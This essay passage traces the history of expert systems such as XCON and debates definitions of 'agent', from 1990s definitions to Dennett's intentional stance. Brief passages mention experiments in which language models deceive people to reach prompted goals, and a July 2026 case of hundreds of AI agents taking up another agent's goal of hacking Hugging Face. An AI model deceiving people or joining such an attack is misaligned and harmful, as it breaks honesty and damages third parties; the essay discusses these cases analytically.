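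Accounts also differ on how many rules XCON had, mainly because they describe it at different times. Stephen Polit wrote *R1 And Beyond* as a Digital employee, and *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) describes the program after seven years of growth.

| Date | Rules (approximate) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | McDermott |
| September 1979 | 750 | McDermott |
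| June 1980 | 500 | McDermott |
| December 1980 | 850 | McDermott |
| About 1981 | 1,000 | Polit |
| 1983–84 | 2,500 | Polit |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Soloway and colleagues |

The number of rules dropped in 1980 because McDermott's team rewrote XCON in a newer version of the rule language. They removed about 100 rules that tested whether a goal had been achieved, because XCON turned out not to need them, and about 150 more by merging duplicates and simplifying.

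### The cost of maintaining the rules

Soloway and colleagues report that about half of XCON's 6,200 rules changed every year. The program still performed satisfactorily, but it was getting harder to change. Polit thought that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. Digital's first XCON group had 12 people, who needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could run the program themselves.

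A commenter on Software Memories' *AI memories*, who helped move XCON from the university to Digital, remembers new rules sending the program into endless loops. Programmers spent hours finding the cause, and eventually added a counter that forced the rules to run in a fixed order. This defeated much of the purpose, because the interpreter was supposed to choose the best rule by itself. The comment is one person's recollection decades later, but McDermott's account supports its claim that the early version handed some of the work to conventional Lisp code.

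XCON was unusual in getting far enough to have this problem. Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal (1987), in *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support*, describe their program as one of very few rule-based expert systems that had ever gone into operation.

Digital responded by organising the rules better. It developed a new rule language, RIME, and began writing XCON's successor in it. *Expert systems for configuration at Digital* (Barker and O'Connor, 1989) looks back on a decade of this work, which by then included a group of configuration systems. So in the best-known case, the company kept its rules and did not switch to a constraint solver, at least during the 1980s.

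### One task in rules and in constraints

A small invented example shows why other companies changed their method. A shop builds computers from these parts:

| Part | Capacity | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Small case | 3 slots | $100 |
| Large case | 6 slots | $180 |
| Small power supply | 200 watts | $40 |
| Large power supply | 400 watts | $90 |

A customer orders circuit cards that need 3 slots and 240 watts in total. A rule-based program could choose the case and power supply with four rules:

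- If there is no case and the cards need at most 3 slots, add the small case.
- If there is no case and the cards need 4 to 6 slots, add the large case.
- If there is no power supply and the cards need at most 200 watts, add the small supply.
- If there is no power supply and the cards need more than 200 watts, add the large supply.

The program adds the small case and the large supply, which cost $190.

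A constraint solver treats the case and the supply as two variables with two possible values each. One constraint requires the case to have at least as many slots as the cards need, and the other requires the supply to provide at least as many watts as they need. Two of the four combinations satisfy both constraints, and the solver picks the cheaper one, which again costs $190.

Now the shop starts selling a 300-watt supply for $60 that takes up one of the card slots. With the obvious new rule, the program would choose it whenever the cards need 201 to 300 watts. But then this customer's cards and supply together need 4 slots, so they don't fit in the small case. If someone changes the case rules to count the supply's slot, the program chooses the large case and the total rises to $240.

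A better rule would add the new supply only if the cards need 201 to 300 watts and the number of slots they need is neither 3 nor 6. Because this rule also uses the number of slots, an interpreter like XCON's would apply it instead of the old rule for the large supply, and nobody would have to edit the other rules. McDermott considered such incremental growth a strength of rule-based languages. The drawback is that a rule about power now depends on the sizes of the cases.

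In the constraint version, someone adds the supply to the parts table and changes the slot constraint to count any slot the supply takes up. The solver then finds that the small case with the 400-watt supply is still cheapest.

The difference is larger when the shop adds a four-slot case for $120. The constraint version needs one more row in its table, and the solver finds that the new case and the 300-watt supply together now cost only $180. In the rule version, the rule for the 300-watt supply is now wrong, because the program should choose that supply for cards that need 3 slots but not for cards that need 4. Both case rules also have to count the supply's slot and wait until the program has chosen a supply, and the new case needs its own rule. Rules become hard to maintain because each one combines a fact about the product with a decision about what to do next.

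Sanjay Mittal and Felix Frayman (1989) described configuration in terms of components and constraints. Each component has properties and ports where it can connect to others, and constraints limit what can connect to what. An ordinary constraint problem has a fixed list of variables, but adding a component can bring in new choices. In 1990, Mittal and Brian Falkenhainer therefore proposed constraints that switch variables on and off.

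Searching for a solution can also take a lot of computation. Twenty choices with five options each give about 95 trillion combinations, although a solver can rule out most of them without trying each one. XCON mostly avoided this search because its rules included the specialists' knowledge of which step to take next.

### What replaced rules in each task

AT&T's PROSE, which configured telephone equipment, shows configuration partway through the change. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993), in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, cite XCON's maintenance costs as a drawback of the kind of rules it used. They kept their product knowledge separate from the rest of the program. For example, one type of shelf had seven slots for two kinds of circuit pack, so PROSE stored the condition that the two kinds could not total more than seven. PROSE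 could use the same knowledge to produce a configuration or to check one that a customer had worked out.

Some of AT&T's products changed nearly as fast as Digital's, so the new method did not reduce the number of changes, though Wright and colleagues found it easier to keep up with them. PROSE was not a general constraint solver. Its language could not express negation and still included simple if-then rules. Later commercial products also combined constraints and rules. IndustryWeek's *Calico Technology* describes a configurator with "constraint- and rules-based models" and reports that Cisco's order-entry errors fell by 30% after its sales staff began using it. An Oracle manual for configuration software has a section on "assembly inclusion rules".

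Scheduling relied on both constraint solvers and mathematical programming, which finds the lowest cost or highest return subject to equations and inequalities. Airlines were already using mathematical programming to assign crews in the 1960s, before expert systems were commercially available, so it can't simply be their successor. Expert systems and constraints were also sometimes used together. ISIS, a factory-scheduling program that Mark Fox developed at Carnegie Mellon in the early 1980s, was an expert system whose search relied on constraints. For the Hubble telescope, Lindenmayer and colleagues' rule-based program turned astronomers' proposals into the parameters needed for scheduling, while Spike, the long-range scheduler, treated scheduling as a constraint problem.

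In diagnosis, the main problem was uncertainty. MYCIN's designers used numbers called certainty factors. If two rules supported a conclusion with factors a and b, the program combined them as a + b(1 − a), so two rules at 0.7 gave 0.91. That is too high if both rules depend on the same smear, because contamination would make both unreliable. A Bayesian network is a graph of which variables depend on which, with probabilities attached, and it can represent the possible contamination as a common cause. David Heckerman, Eric Horvitz and Bharat Nathwani used one in Pathfinder, which helped diagnose lymph node diseases, and they still called it an expert system.

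Paolo Amoroso asked an online AI forum in 2005 what had happened to expert systems in industry. One reply, from someone who had worked on several such projects, described fraud detection. Early rule-based systems matched the best methods of the time, but fraudsters kept changing their tactics, and after hundreds or thousands of rules had been added, the interactions between them became unmanageable. HNC Software came to dominate the market with models trained on past transactions. Its engineers still designed the inputs, such as the speed a cardholder would need to travel between two purchases. They also kept some rules at the end of the process, because the law limited when a bank could contact a customer again about the same suspected fraud.

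Another participant, whose company sold control systems for mineral-processing plants, replied that rules were still the core of its products and that two installations had been running since the mid-1980s. The seller had an obvious interest in saying so, but rules may suit a processing plant better than they suit card fraud, where people adapt to avoid detection.

FICO, another vendor, argues in *Isn’t the business rules hype just a re-labeling* that the old expert systems tried to solve a whole problem alone, while a modern rule engine is a service that other software calls for particular decisions. Companies can also trace and update the modern engine's rules, FICO says, and they now write their own rules where they used to buy them ready-made. That last difference is smaller than it sounds, because Digital's specialists supplied XCON's rules. According to Software Memories, FICO, formerly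 called Fair Isaac, came to own Neuron Data, one of the later expert-system firms.

Most of the businesses that sold expert systems failed. At a meeting recorded in the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018), several of their founders and other participants disagreed about why. Edward Feigenbaum, a founder of the field, quoted a Fujitsu executive who had told him that getting the knowledge was too hard. Doug Lenat blamed tools that customers found too complicated, and Brad Allen thought that early government money had given the sellers a false idea of their market. The market analyst Paul Harmon argued that most companies had never needed such systems. These explanations concern the industry, and a company can fail even if its software works, especially when customers learn to build their own.

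### What this history implies about agency

On one reading, expert systems were simply renamed. People called the programs experts and said they had knowledge, and once engineers understood the programs, they called them rule engines and product configurators. McDermott himself described XCON after its test as "a very inexperienced configurer". One person who answered Amoroso partly blamed the saying "once it works, it's not AI". The term's boundaries were also unclear, since the same person recalled Carl Engelman insisting that Macsyma, a mathematics program with no rules in the usual sense, was an expert system. A sceptic can reasonably expect the same to happen to the term "agent".

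Renaming a program doesn't change what it does. XCON would have put the same boards in the same slots whatever Digital called it. Likewise, if people stopped using the word "agent", they could still ask whether a particular system keeps working toward a result when conditions change.

The other reading is that nobody offered expert systems as a theory of agency, so their fate is little evidence for or against one. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) treated MYCIN as a program for a single task, with ready-made tactics and no ability to reason from first principles. In MYCIN, a goal was just a conclusion the program was trying to establish, and XCON had rules that tested for goals but didn't need them. XCON would probably also fail the test that Kenton and colleagues propose for agents. If Digital had redesigned a rack so that the usual layout stopped working, XCON would have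 kept producing that layout until someone changed its rules. XCON together with its maintenance staff would have adapted, much as the thermostat does if its designers count as part of the system.

The second reading is more convincing, but XCON's history bears on the sceptic's claim that a term without a rigorous definition has no determinate content. Digital evaluated XCON without first defining expertise. It asked for a program that could configure at least 75% of orders correctly, and had six specialists check 50 of them. This worked because the specialists could agree on what a correct configuration was. A similar test for agency would need people to agree on which behaviour counts as agency, and they already disagree about whether the thermostat's does.

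## The case for giving up the word "agent"

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, Drew McDermott (1976) warned his fellow AI researchers against naming a program after the ability they hoped it would have. A programmer who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what needs to be shown, and McDermott gave "GOAL" as another example. He advised calling the loop "G0034" and then trying to convince somebody that G0034 does some part of understanding. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell revived the passage in 2021, and the online essay *desystemize 5* repeats it from her.

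McDermott called such labels wishful mnemonics. One of his examples was the General Problem Solver, a program that solved puzzles. He thought its name had caused needless excitement and proposed "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher" instead.

We can repeat the exercise with the coding loop by renaming it G0034, its goal "text 1" and its plan "text 2". An observer can still see that G0034 tries a second edit after the first one fails. But the new names give no reason to think that text 2 produces the edits, or that G0034 would try to stop an engineer from switching it off. A sceptic suspects that people believe such things mainly because of the word "agent".

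McDermott did not rule out that someone could justify using these words, though. In a summary that borrows McDermott's title, *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, Ireson-Paine describes the mistake as naming part of a program after what its programmer would like it to do, when it actually does something else. Fikes and Nilsson avoided this mistake with "goal" in STRIPS, because every theorem about plans would still hold if they had called the goal "set 7".

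Changing the vocabulary may not achieve much by itself. *wishful mnemonics* (2023) quotes Philip Agre on researchers who pair a new technique with a new way of talking. He says a working system also needs many existing methods, which can pull the new technique back toward the old mechanisms and words.

### The definitions of the 1990s

Few AI researchers studied agents as such until the 1990s, according to Timaite and Castelle. By then, Brooks and others had begun building robots to cope with changing surroundings, and other groups were dividing problems among several programs. The World Wide Web also gave people more information than they could handle, which made software assistants attractive. These groups had different kinds of system in mind. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, suspected that each definition of "agent" grew out of the examples its author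 was working with.

Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings tried to bring some order in 1995 by separating a weak notion from a strong one. An agent in the weak sense has four properties:

- autonomy: it works without direct human intervention and has some control over its actions and internal state;
- social ability: it communicates with other agents, possibly including people;
- reactivity: it responds in good time to changes around it;
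- pro-activeness: it takes the initiative in pursuit of goals.

The strong notion adds mental states, such as knowledge, belief and intention.

The weak notion depends on how much control counts as "some", and on what counts as communicating. Franklin and Graesser ask whether a payroll program with a graphical interface and a very primitive communication language would qualify. The strong notion requires deciding whether a program has beliefs, which is no easier than deciding whether it is an agent. Wooldridge and Jennings knew they hadn't ended the argument, and repeated a remark by Carl Hewitt, another AI researcher, that "what is an agent?" embarrasses people who work on agents just as "what is intelligence?" embarrasses the rest of AI. They thought the disagreement hardly mattered while people were building useful systems, but that "agent" could become a noise word if nobody discussed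 it.

Russell and Norvig took the opposite approach in their 1995 textbook, defining an agent broadly as anything that can be viewed as perceiving through sensors and acting through effectors. Franklin and Graesser point out that if receiving input is sensing and producing output is acting, every program is an agent. Russell and Norvig described the notion as a tool for analysing systems, not a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. In a later edition, they grant that a pocket calculator can be viewed as an agent that chooses to display "4" after receiving "2 + 2 =", but add that this would hardly help anyone understand the calculator.

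This is reasonable in a textbook on how to design programs. It is much less useful for warning people about agents in particular, because the warning would then apply to everything with an input and an output.

Franklin and Graesser collected ten definitions of "agent", along with a list of frequently asked questions from an agents mailing list whose writers declined to define the word. For many of the definitions, they asked whether an ordinary payroll program would count as an agent. Pattie Maes of MIT required an agent to act autonomously toward the goals its designers gave it, in a complex and changing environment, and Franklin and Graesser were not sure whether this excluded the payroll program. IBM required "some degree of independence", and they wondered whether a payroll program that started itself on a certain day of the month would qualify. José Brustoloni required purposeful action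 in the real world, which excludes payroll programs and all other software. The definition for SodaBot, an MIT system, was about programs that hold dialogues and negotiate, and had almost nothing in common with the ones listed before it.

Franklin and Graesser then proposed their own definition. An autonomous agent is part of an environment, and it senses and acts on that environment over time in pursuit of its own agenda. Its actions affect what it will sense later. The agenda can come from evolution or from a designer.

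A thermostat meets every condition. It is part of a room that it senses and heats for years, a designer gave it the agenda of holding the set point, and the heat it turns on changes its next reading. Franklin and Graesser accepted this result, saying that strange things sometimes happen at the extremes. In their view, the payroll program fails because its output doesn't normally affect its later input, and because it runs once and then stops until somebody calls it again.

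But it is easy to change the payroll program so that it passes. Many payroll systems keep a running total of each employee's pay and tax for the year, so in March the program reads figures it wrote in February. If it also starts itself every month, it acts over time at least as much as a thermostat that is idle all summer. Few people would say that a running total and a monthly schedule make it an agent.

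| Definition | Is a thermostat an agent? | Is a payroll program an agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig | Yes | Yes, if reading input is perceiving |
| Maes | Probably not, since a room is a simple environment | Unclear |
| Wooldridge and Jennings (weak notion) | No, since it communicates with nobody | Unclear |
| Brustoloni | Probably | No |
| Franklin and Graesser | Yes | No, unless it reads its own earlier output and keeps running |

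Franklin and Graesser conceded that their definition was probably too broad to be useful, and expected researchers to add requirements, such as learning or mobility, for particular purposes. They also said it would fail in borderline cases, because only mathematical concepts have sharp boundaries. A sceptic can answer that a definition was supposed to decide borderline cases such as the thermostat and the payroll program.

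### Logics of belief, desire and intention

Researchers who preferred the strong notion produced exact definitions. They started from the philosopher Michael Bratman's 1987 argument that an intention is more than a strong desire. Someone can want to go to two parties on the same evening but can't sensibly intend to go to both. Someone who intends to see a dentist at ten on Tuesday works out how to get there and turns down a meeting at that time.

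Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque turned this into a logic in 1990. They represented a person's beliefs by the set of futures the person considers possible. The person believes whatever is true in all of these futures. The person also chooses a smaller set of these futures, and whatever is true in all of the chosen ones is a goal.

Suppose a patient with a bad tooth believes only two futures are possible. In one, a dentist fills the tooth and it hurts. In the other, she stays at home and has neither the filling nor the pain of getting it. She chooses the first. The filling and the pain both occur in every future she has chosen, so both are her goals.

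Almost nobody would say that she intends the pain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the standard conception of action treats something that an intentional action merely generates as unintentional. Cohen and Levesque agreed that people need not intend the side effects they expect, so they made intention stricter than having a goal. It requires a persistent goal, meaning that the person wants something to be true later, believes that it isn't true yet, and won't give up the goal until they believe either that it has come true or that it never will.

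The patient's goal of having pain can fail the third condition. If the dentist tells her that an anaesthetic may work, she starts to consider a painless filling possible, and she can choose futures with a filling whether or not they include pain. The filling is then still a goal, but she has given up pain as a goal without having felt it or ruled it out, so that goal wasn't persistent.

But suppose nobody mentions an anaesthetic. She expects pain until the drill starts, and then it hurts. Pain stayed among her goals until she believed she was in pain, so it meets all three conditions. Whether she had a persistent goal of being in pain therefore depends on whether somebody later tells her about an anaesthetic, although she dislikes the pain equally in both cases.

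Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff offered a different solution in 1991. They gave beliefs, goals and intentions separate sets of futures, and allowed the set for goals to include a future that the patient doesn't expect, such as a filling without pain. She gets a filling in all of these futures but avoids pain in at least one, so pain isn't a goal even if she is certain that fillings always hurt. This gives the right answer about the dentist, but the logic doesn't determine which unexpected futures belong in the set. The person writing the model has to include the painless filling, and will do so because the patient doesn't intend the pain.

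Both logics also assume too much about reasoning. In *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, Gardner and Baulin (2025) mention the problem of logical omniscience. In formal theories of this kind, an agent knows everything that follows from its beliefs, so anyone who knew the rules of chess would also know whether White can always force a win.

Engineers built working systems on these ideas, although the programs didn't reason with the full logics. Georgeff's group applied his Procedural Reasoning System to diagnosing faults in the Space Shuttle's thrusters. In that system, a belief was an entry in a database, and an intention was a procedure that the program had chosen and partly carried out. McDermott's question here is whether the entry does any part of what a belief does.

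The logics are evidence against the claim that nobody has defined intention rigorously. But they don't help much in deciding which systems have intentions, because they describe how beliefs and intentions are related in something that already has both.

### Agency as something people attribute

Timaite and Castelle think it is a mistake to look for agency as a property of individual systems. They searched Google Scholar for phrases such as "language agent", read the most cited results, and followed citations in both directions to find the definitions people relied on. They then picked a few definitions they considered typical.

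They compared the definitions using a grid adapted from the linguistic anthropologists Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman. Half of the grid covers flexibility, meaning whether an agent controls its behaviour, designs it to accomplish something, and anticipates how others will react. The other half covers accountability, meaning whether others praise or blame the agent, and whether it has rights and duties to act and to give reasons. Their table for the 1990s has six definitions, including those of Maes, Russell and Norvig, Wooldridge and Jennings, and Franklin and Graesser. All six include control and design, but only Cristiano Castelfranchi's includes any accountability, because he thought an agent that benefits from another's action may be expected to return the favour.

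Timaite and Castelle conclude that agency is something people attribute in the course of dealing with one another. If so, AI systems contain no quantity of agency that could increase, and it makes no sense to say that they have "increasing agency", as Alan Chan and colleagues did in 2023. People may well be growing more willing to treat chatbots as agents, but that would be a change in people's attitudes.

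They also argue that calling a product an agent is convenient for companies, because a company can then blame the product when something goes wrong. They expect disputes over who is to blame when AI agents fail, and favour a system of licences under which society grants a machine a limited kind of agency and somebody is accountable for the machine.

Their criticism extends to safety research. In some experiments on deception, researchers tell a language model that it wants something, then report that it deceived somebody to get it. Timaite and Castelle argue that these researchers treat the model as an agent before the experiment begins, so it is unsurprising that they find one. They compare the researchers to diviners looking for the hidden cause of a misfortune.

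This is a fair objection to an experiment whose prompt contains the goal and most of the reasoning, but not to every experiment. A researcher can leave the goal out of the prompt, or change what the deception would achieve, and see whether the model still deceives anyone.

Timaite and Castelle's charge that the 1990s definitions are incoherent is weaker, because it assumes that accountability is fundamental to agency, and most of the people they criticise did not share that assumption. A wolf changes direction when the deer it is chasing does, though nobody holds the wolf accountable or expects it to return a favour. A reader who calls the wolf's behaviour "agency" will not find the definitions incoherent for leaving out accountability.

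Even if agency is something people attribute to systems, they may be responding to real differences between those systems. Timaite and Castelle's own example of a licence illustrates this. California granted self-driving cars permission to operate and has also withdrawn it. Those were social decisions, but they depended on how the cars drove. The same is true of other attributed properties, such as creditworthiness. Lenders decide who is creditworthy, but they mostly go by whether the person repays debts. People can also be more or less creditworthy, so agency could come in degrees even if people attribute it.

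The worry about blame is more practical. Calling something an agent needn't excuse the company that made it. Employees are agents by anyone's definition, and courts already hold employers liable for much of what employees do at work. Timaite and Castelle cite legal scholars who think this kind of liability could cover AI systems. But a company that wants to avoid blame can still use the word to confuse customers, which is a good reason to be careful with it in advertising and contracts.

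### Goals that come from outside

Xing, Deng and Hou (2026), in *Critique of Agent Model*, would keep the word "agency" but withhold it from most of what companies now sell as AI agents. They say genuine agency requires a system to have its own structures for goals, identity, decision-making, self-regulation and learning. They call a system "agentic" if its competence comes from a workflow that engineers built around it, and "agentive" if its capabilities come from within. In a passage quoted by Downes (2026), they treat learning as continuous, with the system updating its own parameters from what happens during use and from experience it simulates.

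The coding loop meets almost none of the criteria. A user supplies the goal, ordinary software decides when to call the model and when to stop, and the model's parameters usually stay fixed while the loop runs. Xing and colleagues still favor building agents, and they propose an architecture that contains all five structures. In a comment posted with *Critique of Agent Model*, Deng wrote that better agents come from "models that can harness themselves".

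Their view seems partly right, because calling a whole system an agent may give the model credit for an engineer's work when the engineer has built most of the system's behaviour into the software around the model. The same happened with XCON, where specialists had supplied the knowledge that made search unnecessary.

The problem is the requirement that an agent generate its own goals. An engineer might give a coding loop the task of making a failing test pass, while an identical loop generates the same task for itself. If both receive the same text, they make the same edits, and an obstacle that stops one will stop the other. The origin of the goal makes no difference to how the system pursues it. The requirement is also hard to apply to people, who get many of their goals from parents, employers and evolution. An accountant who prepares a tax return because her manager asked her to is still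 an agent while she does it.

Other researchers deliberately don't count the goal as part of the agent. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of systems built on language models, starts from Wooldridge and Jennings and defines an agent by a loop in which the system perceives, keeps track of its state, decides, acts, and adjusts to the result. The goal and the environment are conditions of a particular run, not components of the agent. The coding loop meets this definition, but a fixed script that runs the same way whatever happens does not.

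In one recent case, the goal came from outside each system but not from a person. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes the belief that a goal always belongs to the human operator as an old reflex, and gives a counterexample from July 2026. An AI agent supplied the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and hundreds of other AI agents took it up. By Xing and colleagues' standard, those hundreds probably lacked genuine agency. If so, a group of systems can do serious damage without genuine agency.

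Where a goal comes from does matter for some predictions. When the test passes, the loop with a supplied task stops and waits, but a system that generates its own tasks may start on something nobody asked for. An operator can also redirect the loop by changing its instructions. Xing and colleagues have identified a difference that safety researchers should care about, and they could describe it as one between systems that set their own goals and systems that don't, without deciding which are agents.

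### Whether the concept holds research back

Gardner and Baulin ask whether AI would progress faster without the idea of an agent. They repeat the common complaint that the field has no consensus on what an agent is, and add that broad formal definitions can include soap bubbles and thermostats. They reserve "agential" for systems that produce and maintain themselves, currently only living organisms, and say that "agentic" AI only appears to have agency.

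A language model turns text into large arrays of numbers and multiplies them together in many layers. Gardner and Baulin's main argument is that words like "belief" and "planning" add nothing mathematical to this description and can hide what the system is doing. They fear that researchers will try to build vague mental states instead of improving exact operations.

One of Gardner and Baulin's examples is active inference, a theory on which an agent perceives and acts to reduce its surprise. Both work at the Active Inference Institute and know the theory well. Under some assumptions, active inference is equivalent to a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Active inference represents beliefs and preferences explicitly, and they report that this can require more computation than learning a policy directly. They take this as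 a sign that removing the human-like parts makes systems more efficient.

Reinforcement learning is a poor example of doing without agents, since its textbooks also describe an agent that acts in an environment and receives rewards. The comparison is still useful as a case where the choice of concepts affects the engineering, but it favours one way of building agents over another. Gardner and Baulin's preferred alternatives, which include computing with the physical properties of materials, would need to outperform agent-based systems on some task before anyone could say that the concept had held research back.

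The argument from arrays of numbers has a more general weakness, because a complete description at one level doesn't make a description at another level useless. Weather forecasters speak of storms although a storm consists entirely of molecules, and Dennett made a similar point about predicting chess computers by their goals. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) considers a system whose training only reduces a measure of error, without reference to belief or truth. Some of its internal states could still work as representations or beliefs, as a by-product. Researchers have to check each system to find out whether any do, because the fact that everything inside is arithmetic doesn't settle it.

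Some computer scientists want to use the concept more. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) uses "agency" for computation that is persistent, autonomous and goal-directed and that takes place in an open environment. An environment is open if the system has to interpret descriptions of what it observes and what it can do, because nobody has given it a complete model of the task. A coding loop often works in such an environment, but a thermostat does not. Each of the four properties existed in earlier systems, but the paper claims that only recent general-purpose systems combine them.

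The lack of consensus that Gardner and Baulin describe is real and continuing, but it is much less clear that a science needs such consensus. Biologists have never agreed on a definition of life. NASA uses one that requires a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution, but it is unclear whether this includes mules, which usually can't reproduce, or viruses, which need a host cell. Biologists haven't agreed on a definition of "species" either. Ernst Mayr defined species in 1942 as groups of populations that can interbreed, but bacteria reproduce without mating and nobody can test whether two fossils would have bred. Other biologists define species by ancestry or ecological role, and in 1997 Richard Mayden listed more than 20 species concepts.

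Biologists still use the words "species" and "life" to make discoveries. When two of them disagree about how many species of a bird there are, each can say which definition they are using and what evidence would change the count. When the Viking landers looked for life on Mars in 1976, scientists had no agreed definition of life, but they had specific predictions to check. One experiment gave the result that its designers had expected from living organisms, while another instrument found no sign of the organic molecules that organisms would contain. Most scientists concluded that a chemical reaction had produced the first result.

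The comparison with "species" is a good answer to the claim that a term without an agreed definition has no determinate content, but it does less to show that "agent" is as useful. Biologists agree about nearly all everyday cases, such as horses and rocks, and argue mostly about unusual ones, whereas people disagree about whether even the thermostat and the coding loop are agents. "Species" has also supported predictions across thousands of studies, and anyone defending "agent" in the same way has to produce similar predictions.

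## Agency as a description relative to an observer

Daniel Dennett thought that once we know it is useful to treat a system as an agent, there is no further question of whether it really is one. On this view, describing a system in terms of goals is a way of predicting it that can work well or badly. Timaite and Castelle also treat agency as something people attribute, but they are concerned with praise, blame and duties, while Dennett was concerned mainly with prediction.

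### Three ways to predict a system

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three strategies for predicting what a system will do. In the physical stance, one predicts from what the system is made of and the laws of physics. In the design stance, one ignores the materials and assumes that the system will do what it is designed to do, as people do when they expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time. In the intentional stance, one treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

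All three of Dennett's stances work for the thermostat. In many older models, a strip made of two metals bends as it cools until it closes an electrical contact, so an engineer can predict the switching from physics. A householder can predict it from the dial setting. Dennett was also willing to say that the thermostat turns off the boiler when it comes to believe the room is warm enough, but talking about beliefs gives the same predictions and saves no effort.

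The intentional stance has a clear advantage for predicting AlphaZero's moves. A chess player who assumes AlphaZero wants to win can immediately predict that it will usually take an undefended queen. Nobody could predict its next move by following the electrons in its chips, and calculating the move by hand from its program would take far too long. Predictions from the intentional stance are rough, however. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) estimated that the stance can usually eliminate only 90% of the legal moves, which leaves three out of 30. Similarly, if we assume that the coding loop is trying to make a test pass, we can predict that it will try another edit after a failure, but not which edit.

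The physical stance is enough for a rock. *Agents and Devices* points out that someone who says a thrown stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola. Dennett discussed a similar case, a lectern that supposedly believes it is in the best possible place and wants to stay there. This description predicts nothing that people didn't already know.

Dennett held that a system has beliefs in the fullest sense if the intentional strategy reliably predicts much of its behaviour. He compared the strategy with astrology. If birth dates did predict some people's lives, those people would be "astrological systems", and it would be worth finding out why the method worked on them. As far as anyone knows, there are no such people. Whether a strategy works on a system is therefore a matter of fact, although someone has to try it to find out.

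*Contextual emergence of intentionality* (2014) argues that predictability is necessary but not sufficient for having beliefs. For example, an observer could predict a remote-controlled robot very well by attributing beliefs to it that actually belong to its operator.

*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a unity condition. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to different sensory inputs, and probably no physiological feature is shared by all these behaviours and absent from the rest. In each case, though, the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it. A thermostat probably fails this condition because a single mechanism explains everything it does. The coding loop seems to do better, since it might get a test to pass by editing a function, installing a missing package or changing a setting. But one neural network produces all three actions, so someone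 could still say that a single mechanism explains them.

### Whether the patterns are real

Dennett argued that the intentional stance picks out real patterns, in response to the worry that it can make goals sound like useful fictions. He illustrated this with a picture of 900 dots. Each row alternates between ten black dots and ten white ones, forming bars, but random noise has changed some of the dots. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. The alternative is to send a short description of the bars and a list of exceptions. Identifying one dot out of 900 takes about 10 bits, so the list for a picture with nine wrong dots needs only about 90 bits. With enough noise, the saving disappears.

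Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is more efficient than listing every data point, whether or not anyone can think of that description. An observer's senses, knowledge and interests affect which patterns they notice, but not whether a shorter description is possible.

Dennett made a similar argument about people by imagining Martians who can predict everything on Earth from physics. A woman answers the phone, learns that her husband is bringing his boss to dinner, and asks him to buy wine. A person who overhears her can predict that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle. To make the same prediction, a Martian has to calculate every turn the car makes. If a road were closed, the husband would take a different one and still arrive with the wine. A Martian who knew only the physics would miss what these routes have in common. In a passage that Lancaster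 University's *The intentional stance* reproduces, he concludes that such patterns persist through disturbances that might as well be random.

Philosophers of physics use a similar test. *Everett and Structure* proposes "Dennett's criterion", under which a pattern is real if theories that include it are useful for explanation and prediction. One example is the quasi-particle, a vibration in a crystal that behaves in most respects like a particle. Physicists have the same kind of evidence for quasi-particles as for ordinary particles, so it would be odd to count only ordinary particles as real.

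The criterion is less exact for goals than for dots, because a goal usually predicts only part of what a system does. Dennett recognised that observers trade accuracy for simplicity, but, as *Computational Mechanics* notes, he didn't work out the trade-off mathematically. To decide whether the thermostat's goal is a real pattern, someone has to say how much simplicity would justify a given loss of accuracy.

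### Every system maximises some utility function

A natural way to define an agent precisely is as a system that maximises a utility function, but without a further condition, everything fits this definition.

A history is a complete record of what a system does and what happens to it. Let h* be the history that actually occurs, and let u be the utility function with u(h*) = 1 and u(h) = 0 for every other history h. Since h* has the highest possible utility, nothing else the system could have done would have scored higher, so the system maximised u. This proof applies to any system. If h* is the history in which a rock rolls down a hill and stops against a fence, the rock has maximised u.

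*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) avoids the objection that nobody could write down u until the rock had stopped. It supposes that an observer already knows how a system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs. The observer attributes to the system a goal, which is to make some success event happen at least once, and beliefs about its environment, which need not be true. The paper proves that for every deterministic system (one that always responds in the same way to the same inputs), there is some goal and set of beliefs that make its policy the only optimal one. This is because the observer can always say that the system believes any departure from its actual policy would permanently destroy its chance of success. For example, the observer could say a thermostat believes that it can never succeed if it fails even once to turn on the heat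 at 18 degrees.

A random system can't have a uniquely optimal policy in this sense. Suppose the optimal policy is to go left half the time and right half the time. Its chance of success is the average of the chances from always going left and always going right. Neither can be higher than the optimum, so both must equal it, and always going left would be just as good. But one can still interpret a random system trivially, by attributing to it a goal that every policy achieves equally well.

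Requiring the attributed beliefs to change rationally over time doesn't help much. McGregor and colleagues prove that if a policy is optimal for some goal and beliefs, the observer can update the beliefs on each new action and input, and the rest of the policy will still be optimal. However, the observer must update as if the system had not yet succeeded. Suppose the system can't tell whether it has already succeeded. There is a 90% chance that it has, in which case action A would bring a second success, and a 10% chance that it has not, in which case it needs action B. It should choose B, because a second success would add nothing.

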